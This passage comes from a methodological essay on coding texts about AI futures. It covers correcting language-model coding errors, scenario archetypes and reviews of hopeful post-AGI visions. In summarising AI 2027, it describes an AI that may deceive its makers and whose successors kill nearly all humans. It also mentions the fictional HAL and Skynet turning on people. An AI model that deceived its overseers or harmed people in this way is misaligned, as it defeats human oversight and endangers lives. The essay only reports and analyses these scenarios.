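When half of the texts contain the theme, the model flags 55 percent of all texts (45 correctly and 10 by mistake), which is close to the true share. When only a tenth contain it, the model flags 27 percent (9 correctly and 18 by mistake), almost three times the true share. The overestimate is largest for rare themes because more texts lack the theme and can be flagged by mistake.

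The model's errors also distort comparisons between groups. If the theme appears in half of all contest entries and a tenth of company essays, the true gap is 40 points but the measured gap is 28. The errors can also create a gap where none exists. This would happen if the theme appeared in half of each group, but the model wrongly flagged 40 percent of the company essays without it because it coded companies' aims as descriptions of the future. The measured rates would then be 55 percent for entries and 65 percent for essays.

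Researchers who know the two error rates can solve the formula for *p*. They rarely know them, so it is safer to hand-code a random sample of the corpus and measure the model's error there:

corrected share = machine share in the whole corpus + (hand-coded share − machine share in the sample)

For example, suppose a model flags 2,700 of 10,000 texts, or 27 percent, as containing a theme. A researcher hand-codes a random sample of 100 and finds the theme in 10, while the model flagged 27 of the same 100. The model's share is 17 points too high in the sample, so subtracting 17 points from the corpus figure gives a corrected share of 10 percent.

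The correction removes the bias, but it doesn't make the estimate precise. In this example, the margin of error is about 8 points either way. The 100 hand codes alone would give 10 percent with a margin of about 6 points, so the researcher would have had a more precise estimate without the model. With a model that finds 95 percent of true cases and wrongly flags only 2 percent of the rest, the margin would shrink to 3 points. Hand coding alone would require nearly 400 texts to reach that margin. More advanced methods, such as the Confidence-Driven Inference that Baumann and colleagues tested, give the machine codes less weight when they are less accurate.

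*Large Language Model Hacking* shows the same trade-off. With 100 human codes alone, the rate of false differences was around 10 percent, compared with 30 to 40 percent when researchers mixed human and machine codes without correction. Corrected estimates also produced few false differences, but they missed real ones more often, by up to 60 percentage points, because correction widens the margin of error.

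The sample must be random, or drawn with known probabilities that the researcher can adjust for. If it contains only texts that the model found difficult, the model's error rate will be higher in the sample than in the rest of the corpus. The sample must also be large enough to include the theme. Desai and colleagues mention a check of 50 out of 68,000 posts. If a theme appears in 2 percent of posts, a sample that size will contain about one example. Researchers who compare entries with essays need a separate sample from each group, because the error rates may differ.

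Hand-coding assumes that each text has a right answer. For texts that don't, Nakamura and colleagues recommend reporting a range. If 12 of 40 essays clearly describe shared gains, 20 clearly don't, and 8 support either reading, the share that describes them is between 30 percent (the 12 clear cases) and 50 percent (those 12 plus the 8 ambiguous ones).

Many collections of AI futures, such as a set of 20 finalists and 14 essays, are small enough for a researcher to code every text by hand. A language model is still useful as an extra reader, because passages it codes differently from the researcher may need a second look. Machine counts are more worthwhile for collections of thousands of stories or posts.

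### Problems specific to texts about AI

Instructions only partly override a language model's existing concept of what it is coding. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, showed this with nine models and several collections of online comments that people had coded for toxicity. They prompted each model to describe what makes content toxic. Models whose descriptions were closer to the definition behind the human codes coded more accurately. Adding definitions or examples corrected only 35 percent of the errors that models made when given just the concept's name. The models' stated confidence stayed between 85 and 91 percent even when the researchers supplied a definition from a different dataset.

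These results are less encouraging than those of Nakamura and colleagues, whose clearer codebook helped most models. Casanova and colleagues used older models and compared the models' codes with fixed human codes, some of which may have been debatable, whereas Nakamura and colleagues recoded the texts by hand under the new rules. Neither team studied scenarios, but a researcher can easily run a similar test before coding AI futures by asking a model what it means for the gains from AI to be widely shared. If the answer is about falling inequality, it doesn't match the codebook's definition.

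Another plausible problem, though harder to judge, is that a model's training data may include the famous scenarios and reviews of them, so its codes could repeat what critics wrote. Casanova and colleagues found that models were no more accurate on online comments they could reproduce from memory. This is mildly reassuring, but it may not apply to famous scenarios, because critics publish essays about those and not about individual comments. Researchers can check for this problem by comparing the model's accuracy on famous texts with its accuracy on unpublished contest entries.

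A model may also fill gaps in a scenario with details common in similar ones. If most accounts of a rich post-AGI world include a universal income, the model might code one as implied in a scenario that never mentions income. To test this, a researcher can delete the sentences about income from several scenarios and see whether the model's coding changes. A program can also check that every supporting quotation appears in the text.

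Refusals could also distort the results. Desai and colleagues describe a study that discarded texts that triggered a model's content filter. A scenario about an engineered pandemic might trigger one too, and dropping such texts would make a collection of AI futures look more hopeful than it is. Researchers should code refused texts by hand.

The model's maker may also have written one of the texts. An OpenAI model, for example, might code OpenAI's essay *Built for broad benefit* more generously than the shared-gains codebook allows, either because its training favors the company's views or because it codes goals as outcomes no matter who wrote the text. Replacing the company's name with a rival's would help distinguish these causes, though the model might still recognize the wording. Comparing models from several companies would also help, but they may share training data and errors, so the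 researcher still needs hand-coded essays from each company.

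## Do scenarios and science fiction fall into a few recurring types?

Some researchers sort whole texts into scenario archetypes instead of coding one assumption at a time. They often claim that a few types cover nearly every future people have imagined. If that is right, most accounts of life after AGI are variations on older stories, and a reader could learn a good deal about each one from a single label.

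### Dator's four piles

The best-known set of types is the one by Jim Dator of the University of Hawaii, whose categories Fergnani and Jackson fed into their text-mining software. Dator (2009), in *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School*, recalls setting out to find the one true future and meeting many convincing accounts that contradicted each other. Dator then began to collect the accounts themselves, from company plans, laws, politicians' statements, the last chapters of books, science fiction, opinion polls, students and audiences around the world. Eventually Dator decided that they all fell into four piles:

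- Continued growth: the economy keeps growing and changing forever, which is the official view of modern governments.
- Collapse: society breaks down, from whatever cause, and people either die out or fall back to a lower stage of development.
- Discipline: people give up endless growth and organize life around survival, fair distribution or a set of fundamental values.
- Transformation: technology, especially robotics, AI and genetic engineering, changes humanity into a "posthuman" form.

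Dator gives no count of the images, no written rules for sorting them and no second sorter, so the four groups are an expert's judgment. Dator also makes two exceptions, for "flat" images, in which life stays as it is, and for the belief that nobody can know the future. In a 1998 essay quoted in the Institute for the Future's blog post *A Methodological Interlude*, Dator concedes that any such sorting "does violence to the richness" of the material.

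One of Dator's own teaching examples is hard to classify. In a future written for students of space exploration, the United States dominates the world by force, restricts individual rights and promotes common values taken from the Bible. Dator classifies it as continued growth, but the definition of discipline covers societies organized around a religious creed, so another reader could reasonably choose that category.

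None of this matters much for Dator's purpose. In his workshops, each group works out how to live in one unfamiliar future, and the types only have to differ enough to shake people's expectations. Problems start when researchers treat the types as a finding about human imagination, because these workshops and others modeled on them produce texts that fit the scheme by design. For *Four Futures for Occupational Safety and Health*, a project team split into four groups, and each drafted a scenario of 400 to 600 words for its assigned archetype. Finding Dator's four types in those scenarios would only show that the groups had followed their instructions.

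Practitioners have also loosened the definitions. *Leveraging Strategic Foresight to Advance Worker Safety, Health, and Well-Being* replaces Dator's "discipline" with "New Equilibrium", a future where the current system is challenged and changes in some way to regain its balance. This category covers many more texts than Dator's but is less informative about each one.

### Sorting 160 scenarios into an existing scheme

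*Scenario Archetypes* (Hunt, Lombardi and colleagues, 2012) reports a larger and better documented exercise from a British project on urban regeneration. The researchers wanted scenarios for testing whether today's sustainability measures would still work in 40 years, and hoped to adopt an existing set rather than write another. They found more than 450 scenarios published between 1997 and 2011, and sorted more than 160 of them into a scheme proposed in 1997 by the Global Scenario Group, an international research group on development and the environment.

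The scheme has three kinds of world, with two versions of each. In conventional worlds, either market forces or strong government policy steers development. In "great transitions", people adopt new values, leading to either a worldwide "new sustainability paradigm" or "eco-communalism". In "barbarization", societies either become fortresses or collapse. Hunt and colleagues conclude that the scheme has held up well, and that four of the six versions are distinct enough to use with the public.

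The convergence is partly real. The scenarios came from a business council, the OECD, the UN's climate panel and its environment program, among others, and those under market forces resemble each other, with fast growth, heavy consumption and weak environmental policy. But several features of the exercise would have made the scenarios seem similar even if they had been more varied.

Hunt and colleagues began with the six categories, so they could check whether scenarios fit them but were unlikely to discover a seventh. They also listed a scenario under every category it seemed to fit. B1, from the UN climate panel, appears under both policy reform and the new sustainability paradigm. Technogarden appears under both policy reform and barbarization, which are supposed to be very different worlds.

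Loose categories can fit most scenarios by chance. Suppose that any scenario, whatever its content, has an independent 40 percent chance of matching each of six definitions. Then 95 percent of scenarios will match at least one definition (1 − 0.6⁶), and 77 percent will match two or more, which is a sign that the definitions are too loose. A study that reports only how many texts fit a category will therefore look successful with almost any broad scheme, so readers also need to know how many texts fit more than one.

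Many of the scenarios were also related. Hunt and colleagues list twelve references under the name "World Markets" and eleven under "Global Sustainability", probably because British studies kept reusing the same earlier set. These 23 references are closer to two independent sources. In 2005, the president of the Tellus Institute, which had helped set up the Global Scenario Group, made the first comparison with other organizations' scenarios.

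The usual way of writing scenarios may explain some of the remaining similarity. In the two-by-two method, a team picks two uncertainties, takes both extremes of each and writes a story for each of the four combinations. Teams concerned with sustainability tend to pick similar uncertainties, such as whether the world becomes more global or more local. Hunt and colleagues were able to plot ten scenario studies on one pair of axes. Similar sets of four scenarios then recur because the teams asked similar questions.

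So the scenarios do partly converge, but the scheme and the method of writing exaggerate the convergence. It is also limited to texts about development and the environment, and to the scenarios that Hunt and colleagues sorted, about a third of the 450. A scheme built around markets, policy and green values has no obvious place for a future in which machines make the decisions.

### Six types from 140 films

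Fergnani and Song (2020), in *The six scenario archetypes framework*, instead applied grounded theory, a form of inductive coding, to 140 science fiction films set in the future. They did so because, as they explain in *Discovering Six Novel Scenario Archetypes in Science Fiction Films* (2020), practitioners everywhere used Dator's four types, but nobody had rigorously tested whether as few as four types could account for the variation in human imagination.

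They ended up with six types. A blog post, Cherryflava's *Science fiction can help us explore the future better*, reproduces the definitions and gives a film for each:

| Type | The world described | Film genre named in the definition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth & Decay | Corporations rule and technology advances, while living conditions or values decay | Cyberpunk | *Ready Player One* |
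| Threats & New Hopes | Life is much as it is now until a catastrophe looms and governments unite to stop it | Disaster | *Transcendence* |
| Wasteworlds | A catastrophe has happened, and survivors struggle in scattered communities or leave Earth | Post-apocalyptic | *Mad Max: Fury Road* |
| The Powers That Be | Progress has resumed after a catastrophe, under a dictatorship that controls technology | Dystopia | *Aeon Flux* |
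| Disarray | Crime, war, poverty or infertility plagues an otherwise familiar world | None | *Children of Men* |
| Inversion | A superior species or agent outpaces or subjugates humanity | Aliens | *A Quiet Place* |

The novelist and literary scholar Lee (2021) replied sharply in *Beyond archetypes*. Lee doubts that anyone can discover the images in human imagination through this kind of analysis, and points out that *Her*, *Blade Runner* and *Avatar* are all classified as Growth & Decay. Lee adds that five of the six types involve catastrophic change, and that they rely on a stock opposition between dominant powers and rebellious individuals. As an alternative, Lee analyzes a single realist novel, Alan Hollinghurst's *The Stranger's Child*, which follows changing attitudes to one house over several generations, and uses it as a model for short scenarios about smart homes.

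Every classification loses detail, so whether the complaint about the three films matters depends on what the researcher wants to know. *Her* is about a man who falls in love with an operating system, and *Blade Runner* is about hunting down artificial people. Giving both the same label might be acceptable in a study of who runs the economy, but it would hide an important difference in a study of how people might treat AI.

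Lee's remark about catastrophe is harder to answer, especially because five of the six definitions in the table's third column name an established film genre. Fergnani and Song may therefore have rediscovered the categories that studios use to make films and audiences use to choose them. None of the six types is a world where things have simply gone well. Filmmakers' need for conflict would explain this, since a peaceful and prosperous future offers little of it. The six types may therefore describe science fiction films fairly well but be a poor guide to what people can imagine.

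The six types are compatible with Dator's four. Dator could put Growth & Decay under continued growth, Wasteworlds under collapse, The Powers That Be under discipline and Inversion under transformation, and could fit the other two under collapse fairly easily. Researchers can nearly always split a type or merge two, so the number they find depends heavily on how finely they want to divide them.

### Fictional machines instead of fictional worlds

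Other researchers have classified the AI in the stories. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works, both fiction and nonfiction, and arranged what they found in four pairs:

| Hope | Parallel fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
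| Gratification: AI fulfills one's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns against us |

Cave and Dihal link each hope to its fear through control. Machines that do all the work make life easier while people direct them, but could make people obsolete when people don't. This claim is more modest than Dator's, since Cave and Dihal say they categorize "some of the fundamental" hopes and fears, and one story can express several at once. Their scheme is also more useful as a codebook for AI futures, because a coder can record each hope and fear separately instead of assigning the whole text to one category. However, a coder who expects every hope to have a matching fear may infer one that is barely suggested in the text, so the hope and fear in each pair should have separate codes.

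*Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022) used statistics to group 115 fictional AIs. Seven members of a Japanese association of science fiction writers (six critics and one author) helped choose the AIs. Of these, 55 first appeared in Japan and 52 in the United States, and 93 came from novels. Two experts rated each AI on a five-point scale for traits such as friendliness, consciousness, learning ability and human shape. Their agreement was high for judgments of this kind (kappa = 0.86).

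A program then compared the AIs on 11 traits. It began with 115 separate AIs and kept merging the most similar ones into larger groups, which produces a tree of nested groups. The researchers cut the tree at four:

- Human (46 AIs): conscious characters in roughly human form, such as Astro Boy.
- Buddy (26): conscious vehicles and tools that work with people, such as HAL 9000, the spaceship computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.
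- Infrastructure (25): networked systems with broad abilities, such as Skynet in *The Terminator*.
- Machine (18): inflexible automatons with little awareness or language.

HAL, which kills most of the crew it is supposed to help, and Skynet, which tries to exterminate humanity, share groups with helpful machines because most of the traits described what an AI is like, and few described what it does to people. Friendliness was one of the 11 traits, but it did not differ significantly between the groups. The high kappa shows that the experts agreed on the ratings, but it isn't evidence that fictional AI falls into four natural kinds. A clustering program will find groups in almost any data, and the researchers can change the number of groups by cutting the tree higher or lower. The two-dimensional map on which the groups look most distinct captures only 43 percent of the variation in the ratings.

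The group sizes don't measure how common each type is, either. When several AIs were alike, the experts were supposed to keep only the original, so a character with a hundred imitators counted once. That rule suits a survey of the range of ideas, but it means that the 40 percent of the sample classed as Human can't be used to estimate the share of human-like AIs in science fiction as a whole. Osawa and colleagues also acknowledge that the sample leans toward Japanese and American works.

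All of the Infrastructure stories appeared from 1970 onward, as computers and telecommunications spread. If writers needed real networks before they could imagine that kind of AI, the set of types can change, and a scheme built on older fiction may miss types suggested by current technology.

*The Fictional Archetypes of AI* (Peiro, Loup and Aroles, 2025) also arrives at four types, based on a study of films. The researchers searched a film database for keywords about robots and AI, found 113 films, and ran 565 pages of plot summaries through a program that groups text by vocabulary. They then reduced the resulting six classes to four representations by asking whether the AI is an individual or a system, and whether it is for or against humanity. Two questions with two answers each always produce four categories, so the matching number doesn't support Dator's four types or Osawa's. The types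 themselves also differ. HAL is a Buddy in Osawa's scheme but would presumably be an individual against humanity in this one.

### Borrowed motifs in student stories

Types might also recur because people copy them. The student stories collected by Kloetzer and Kloetzer bear on this, since 88 of them describe an undesirable future and the researchers coded each for a motif familiar from science fiction. The writers, students of psychology and education in Switzerland, had ten minutes for each story. The researchers named most of the categories after well-known works:

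| Motif | Content | Stories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall-E* | A dead, polluted world of concrete and waste | 27 | 31% |
| None visible | | 20 | 23% |
| *Blade Runner* | Androids, intelligent computers, people turned into machines | 13 | 15% |
| *Brave New World* | A strict hierarchy, with genetic manipulation | 11 | 13% |
| *Mad Max* | Scattered communities fighting over resources | 7 | 8% |
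| *The Road* | Nuclear apocalypse | 6 | 7% |
| Other | | 4 | 5% |

More than three quarters of the stories therefore contained a recognizable motif. However, the researchers had given students a short lesson on how science fiction stories work, then introduced the exercise as a science fiction game. That would have encouraged students to borrow from films and novels, and a plain question about the future might have led them to borrow less.

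The counts add up to 88, so each story has one label, but some clearly fit several. In one, Lake Neuchâtel has nearly dried up, plagues and wars have passed, and a High Priestess who tightly controls food and water preaches restraint from a castle. That story has the ruined nature of *Wall-E*, the scarcity of *Mad Max* and the hierarchy of *Brave New World*.

The archetypes in the students' stories overlap with those in the film study. *Mad Max* resembles Wasteworlds, and *Brave New World* resembles The Powers That Be. But if the students took their ideas from films, as Kloetzer and Kloetzer believe, the two studies largely observed the same source. The overlap would be better evidence for a deep-seated set of types if the writers had never seen the films.

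### Placing one AI scenario in both schemes

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is a good test of the four-type and six-type schemes because it has one beginning and two endings. In both versions, a company builds an AI that may be deceiving its makers, and a committee must decide whether to continue. In the "race" ending, the committee continues. The AI's successors run a booming robot economy, kill nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030 and spread into space. In the "slowdown" ending, the company pauses, switches to systems that people can understand better, and then builds a superhuman AI that obeys a small committee. People become rich and begin to settle the solar system.

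| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Dator: best fit | Collapse | Transformation |
| Dator: also fits | Transformation | Continued growth |
| Fergnani and Song: best fit | Inversion | None |
| Fergnani and Song: partial fits | Growth & Decay, before the killing | Threats & New Hopes; Inversion |

In Dator's scheme the race ending counts as collapse, because the definition includes human extinction. But it also has most of the defining features of transformation, including intelligent life spreading from Earth into the solar system. A coder could settle this with a rule that the fate of human beings takes priority. Dator seems to have followed a similar rule when compiling a reading list for the four types. Bill Joy's essay *Why the future doesn't need us* is under collapse and Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* is under transformation, though both are about the power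 of robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Under such a rule, however, the main difference between the two types, at least for AI, is whether things go well for people, and Dator insists that none of the four is a good or a bad future. Without the rule, a coder could put both endings under transformation and lose the distinction between human extinction and human prosperity.

The race ending fits the six-type scheme better. It is close to Inversion, in which a superior agent has outpaced humanity and people no longer dominate the planet. The slowdown ending fits none of the types well. Growth & Decay requires corporate rule, a government that stands aside and signs of decay, whereas here officials share control and most people are better off. Threats & New Hopes includes an averted disaster, as this ending does, but assumes life much like today's. The AI has outpaced people, as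 in Inversion, but a few of them still give it orders. The Powers That Be would suit the small committee if a catastrophe had come first. The scheme therefore has no place for a hopeful future with a worrying concentration of power, although this is a natural subject for writing about AGI.

Neither scheme handles time well. *AI 2027* describes rapid growth before either of its endings, so its type depends on the year at which the coder stops. Coding only the latest date described, as in the shared-gains codebook, would help but would ignore most of the text.

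### What a failed scheme would look like

The claim that futures fall into a few types is testable only if some result would count against it. That requires fixed definitions that state what each type excludes, and coders who may answer "none" and who don't know which type the author had in mind. The texts must also be new, which rules out both the films from which the researchers built the types and any scenarios that workshop participants wrote to fit them.

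Suppose coders then sort 100 AI scenarios by Dator's definitions and place 60 in exactly one type, 30 in two or more, and 10 in none. A defender could report that the scheme covers 90 percent of the scenarios, while a critic could report that only 60 percent fit a single type. To avoid this dispute, the researcher has to choose the measure and the passing mark in advance, perhaps 80 scenarios placed in exactly one type and an alpha of at least 0.80.

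A scheme could pass that test and still be uninformative, for example if it sorted scenarios by whether their titles begin with a letter from A to M. The types should also predict something that isn't part of their definitions. Suppose 60 of the 100 scenarios describe a world where most people no longer work for pay. Guessing this every time will be wrong for 40 of them. If knowing the type reduces the errors to 20, the types carry information about how these worlds differ, but if it only reduces them to 38, they carry almost none. The scheme should also outperform other schemes on the same texts. One alternative is the cultural theorist Raymond Williams's typology, which *The Futures of Digital Democracy* uses for its scenarios. It has four kinds of story, each with a utopian and a dystopian version.

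The exceptions need equally strict rules. Dator leaves out flat images of the future because they belonged to societies with little change. But when Kloetzer and Kloetzer asked the same Swiss students for a desirable future, more than half of the 88 stories described one that was like the past, often a happy childhood. In one story, the grass is green, the farms are where they were and "nothing has changed". Dator could exclude such stories as flat, or classify them as discipline, which includes the wish to preserve precious places. As long as he can do either, the stories can't count against his four types. If Dator's followers ruled out both options before reading the stories, more than half of this small collection would need a fifth type.

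## What do reviews of hopeful AI futures find?

None of the six film types describes a world where things have simply gone well, so they are little help in sorting hopeful accounts of life after AGI. The most detailed attempt to sort such accounts is *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a review that appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in the first half of 2026. It has five main clusters:

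| Cluster | How things go well | What has to be true | A problem the reviewer raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation through abundance | AI makes everyone so rich, and deals so easy to reach, that conflict stops paying | Nobody gains decisive power first, and defense is cheaper than attack | A last scramble for position before the abundance arrives |
| Liberal pluralism | Groups live by their own values, and anyone can leave | Leaving stays possible even when some parties are far more capable than others | Somebody has to enforce the right to leave |
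| Waypoint futures | Humanity puts off permanent choices until it understands more | What people learn by waiting is worth the delay | Nobody knows who decides when the waiting ends |
| Cosmic bargains | Humanity accepts a limited part of the universe in a deal with its AI successors | People have leverage, or the AI has its own reasons to keep them | A superintelligent AI may have no need to negotiate |
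| Preference extrapolation | AI works out what people would want on reflection, and acts on it | AI can do this without distorting what people want | Nobody can easily check the result |

### How the clusters work

The abundance argument depends on how much people value having more. Suppose two rulers each hold 10 units of resources and could fight for the other's share. They value every tenfold increase equally, so 10 units are worth 1 point and 10,000 units are worth 4. Losing a war is worth nothing. Winning would leave a ruler with 20 units, worth 1.3 points, so war is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above 77 percent (1 / 1.3). If AI makes both rulers a thousand times richer, peace is worth 4 points and victory 4.3, so the chance has to be above 93 percent. But a ruler who values every unit equally will fight at any odds above 50 percent, however rich both sides become. The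 reviewer lists the assumption that extra resources matter less to people as they get richer as key to the cluster, and adds that abundance doesn't help with status, which one person can gain only at another's expense.

Liberal pluralism starts from the claim that nobody, however wise, may impose a way of life on others. The right to leave any community protects people from being trapped in someone else's utopia. But the authority that guarantees this right must be able to overrule every community, so it is the one institution nobody can leave. Digital minds add another difficulty, because a designer could make them never want to leave, however badly their lives are going.

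Two related ideas make up the waypoint cluster. In the "long reflection", humanity would think through its deepest moral questions before acting on the answers. "Viatopia" is a state of the world that keeps very good futures within reach without choosing one. The reviewer points out that making the world safe enough for a long reflection may, paradoxically, require permanent decisions about world government, AI and space settlement, which people wanted to reflect on first.

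Cosmic bargains have a similar problem. People have little reason to trust an AI's promises unless they can read its intentions, and if they can do that, they could probably build an AI that shares their values, so they wouldn't need the bargain.

The best-known proposal for preference extrapolation is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition". One powerful system would act where people's considered wishes strongly overlap, and would stop in an obvious way if it found no such overlap. In a decentralized version, each person has an AI that works out their wishes and bargains with the other AIs. The reviewer objects that this only improves the values people already hold, so it can't catch a moral error that everyone shares.

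### How the reviewer chose and grouped the texts

The reviewer gives no search procedure and no rules for including texts or assigning them to clusters, and nobody coded the texts a second time. The five clusters are therefore an expert typology like Dator's, though the reviewer claims much less for them. They are "rough clusters" that overlap and work at different levels of abstraction, and a single future can combine several. For example, humanity could spend a waypoint period under liberal rules and then strike a cosmic bargain. A researcher would need to write rules for such combinations before using the clusters to report what share of hopeful futures belongs to each type.

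The review also has shorter entries for five visions outside the clusters, some because they are too concrete and others because they don't fit any one cluster well. One would divide the universe, giving the nearby part to people who care about family and familiar places and the distant galaxies to people with cosmic ambitions. The others are ending suffering through biotechnology, enhancing people within limits, merging with AI, and keeping all real decisions with humans.

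The reviewer deliberately left out concrete worldbuilding, which excludes most of what the Future of Life Institute's contestants wrote. The reviewer also left out "successionist" visions, in which humanity hands the future over to AI, because people disagree about whether that outcome is good. The reviewer acknowledges that the visions come almost entirely from AI safety, effective altruism, the rationalist movement and analytic philosophy, and suggests looking at religious and non-Western thought next. Fifteen people commented on drafts, and at least two of them had written texts recommended in the review.

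The reviewer favors liberal pluralism, supported by technology that makes defense easier than attack, and says so in an appendix. This preference doesn't seem to have made the review easier on liberal pluralism, since it lists five problems for that view and three each for abundance and cosmic bargains. Still, a reader who preferred a fixed goal might have drawn the clusters differently.

An earlier overview, Rudolf Laine and Florence Hinder's *Positive visions for AI* (2024), is more concrete. It describes AI that does people's paperwork and housework and makes agreements much easier to reach, and it discusses what people would do with their time if they no longer had to work. Laine and Hinder mostly present their own picture of AI's benefits and don't compare other people's texts, so their essay is closer to a vision than a review. Both overviews expect large benefits from easier coordination,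 but this overlap is weak confirmation because the 2026 reviewer knew the earlier essay and Laine was one of the fifteen people who commented on drafts of the 2026 review.

### What the reviewer finds missing

The reviewer's main criticism is that hopeful visions tend to describe a stable end state and leave out the dangerous period before it, when AI is advancing quickly, institutions are unfinished and who will hold power is undecided. Choices made in that period will largely determine the outcome, so the visions omit the part that people could act on.

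The reviewer also thinks company leaders' descriptions of success leave hard questions open, such as who governs afterward and what happens when someone pushes AI further. According to the review, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk typically describe success as cured diseases, abundant energy, better education, less work and greater prosperity, all of which the reviewer wants too. The review gives no count of the leaders' essays, and at least one of them, *Built for broad benefit*, raises the question of concentrated power.

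Most visions are also unclear about the role of humans, who might remain the main decision-makers, live as protected beneficiaries of smarter systems, or disappear as a distinct kind of being. They also tend to avoid the question of AI's moral status or assume an answer without saying so. The review probably finds more vagueness about the role of humans because it excludes successionist texts, which are clear about it.

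These findings are expert impressions, because none of them gives the total number of texts behind "most" or "tend to". A researcher could test the finding about transitions by coding whether each text describes no path, lists events along the way, or explains why those events happen. For example, "In 2031 the great powers sign an AI treaty" only lists an event. To count as an explanation, the text would also have to give the reason a country that was ahead in the race agreed to sign.

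The reviewer's other observations are arguments that counting texts wouldn't settle. One is that visions differ in whether they specify a destination, as cosmic bargains do, or a process for reaching good outcomes, as liberal pluralism does. Another is that people who disagree about visions often disagree about more basic questions: which AI threat is worst, whether attack will be easier than defense, and whether there are moral truths to discover. Someone who fears widespread misuse of AI will tolerate more concentrated power than someone who fears a dictator. The reviewer also argues that tools for forecasting, negotiating and coordinating would help in nearly every cluster, so they are a good investment for people who can't decide between the visions.

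David Duvenaud, who helped convene a workshop on post-AGI civilization in July 2025, is gloomier. He says in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* that there is "basically no plan or positive vision out there". *Summary of our workshop on post-AGI outcomes* contains the same remark and adds that nobody has proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests are respected after AGI. The two pages should count as one opinion. It doesn't necessarily contradict the review, since a field can describe many attractive futures without having a convincing way to reach any of them.

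The finding may already be less true. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the *AI 2027* team in July 2026, describes itself as a positive vision of how humanity should navigate the creation of superintelligence (Tremlett, 2026), the subject the reviewer found missing.

### What readers noticed in the contest entries

The worldbuilding contest shows how much the finding about transitions depends on the choice of texts. Every entry had to include a timeline, and the Future of Life Institute describes the results as detailed roadmaps to a desirable future. If 6 of 30 hopeful essays described a path, adding 144 contest entries with timelines would raise the share from 20 to 86 percent. Some of those timelines might count only as lists of events under the three-value code.

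At least one entry goes further and gives a causal account of the transition. In Jackson Wagner's entry, governments make better decisions by adopting prediction markets, new forms of voting and AI research tools. Other countries copy them to keep up economically, and each reform makes the next one easier. The more capable governments then recognize the danger of misaligned AI and agree on a plan for building it safely. Wagner later called part of this account a long shot.

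In the June 2022 forum post *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, Wagner recommends four of the twenty finalists, including Wagner's own. Wagner mainly noticed how much they differed in tone. World 313 reads like a sensible UN report. In World 281, a superintelligent AI designs a fungus that lives in people's bodies and improves their health and intelligence, while humanity conducts its long reflection in hive minds orbiting the sun. World 429 takes a pessimistic view of human motives and institutions, and most of its people can't tell whether a stranger online is human and don't much care.

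The comments below the post show how easily one reader can misread an entry. World 281's entrant explained that the organism doesn't come from a flesh-eating fungus, and that some people in that world only say it does. World 335's entrant joked about being a sentient lichen. Wagner took the joke for a complaint, apologized for mixing up the two worlds and edited the post, but the entrant replied that the edit had only made things more confusing. A codebook for these entries would need a rule for claims that characters believe but the author doesn't.

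Wagner's favorites may also resemble the judges'. After the results came out, a commenter congratulated Wagner on a prize and on predicting the outcome so well. If Wagner and the judges did have similar taste, the recommendations are even weaker evidence of what the other 124 teams wrote.

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute interviewed eight winning teams, about 6 percent of all the teams, for its podcast series *Imagine A World*. The institute says it doesn't endorse any of their ideas and invites listeners to ask whether they would want to live in each world.

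The winners disagree about how much to let AI do. "Core Central" has one advanced AI system for the entire world, and the Future of Life Institute asks whether this would take humanity beyond nation states. CSER, whose researchers were on the team, adds that the system's "Avatars" work as teachers, doctors, therapists and diplomats. Human and Avatar officers at a new UN agency, designed by an AI system, make sure that Core Central considers many cultures and values. In "Hall of Mirrors", by contrast, people develop AGI but keep it away from practical affairs. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine*, narrower AI improves medicine and therapy there but also splits society into media bubbles whose members can't agree on what is true. The Future of Life Institute also explains that another winner, Mako Yass, proposes tests that would reveal an AI system's real intentions before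 its release.

The contest rules required peace and hope but left the role of AI fairly open, so these differences probably reflect the teams' views. But with only eight entries, all chosen by judges, nobody can say how common each view was.

Four of the finalists can also serve as a rough test of the five clusters, because the reviewer didn't use them to build the clusters. World 281 fits the waypoint cluster, since it includes a long reflection. The digital nations in the Kenyan team's entry would fit liberal pluralism if people can move freely between them. The Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World* leaves that open, raising the question of whether countries will choose to go digital or be forced to. Core Central could belong to preference extrapolation because it weighs many people's values, but its officers might be there to protect pluralism. Hall of Mirrors doesn't clearly fit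 any cluster, and another reader might sort all four differently.

Nobody appears to have published a coding of all 144 entries. The Future of Life Institute lists posts, newsletters and podcasts about the contest, but no study of what the entries contain. The amount of text is manageable. At the maximum length, the stories and answers total 828,000 words, which one person could read in about 55 hours at 250 words a minute. Coding them might take several times as long. Getting access to the entries that didn't win would be harder.

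In April 2026, Existential Hope announced that it had analyzed a larger collection of more than 100 conversations and essays on positive futures to find the best technology that doesn't exist yet. Such an analysis could show which inventions hopeful writers want, but not necessarily how they expect society to reach those futures.

### Why students describe bad futures more easily

The Future of Life Institute started its contest because it considered media depictions of the future overwhelmingly dystopian. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) studied how such depictions might affect people's imagination. They interviewed 60 students aged 19 to 23 in Budapest, none of whom studied science or engineering or worked in information technology. They held 30 interviews between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 30 between October 2024 and February 2025.

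The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very negative and a very positive future with AI and robots, without considering how likely they were. They asked separately what the student actually expected. This separation is the best feature of the design, because a person may easily picture a robot war without expecting one.

Most of these students didn't believe in it. They thought films exaggerated real problems, and often placed the worst outcomes 100 or 200 years away. But they could easily describe bad futures, using *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* and *Black Mirror*. Their descriptions of good futures were usually short and abstract, such as better health care and education, or close to the present, with robots that wash the dishes and homes that respond to voice commands. More than half said the negative future was easier to talk about, and a smaller group said the positive one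 was.

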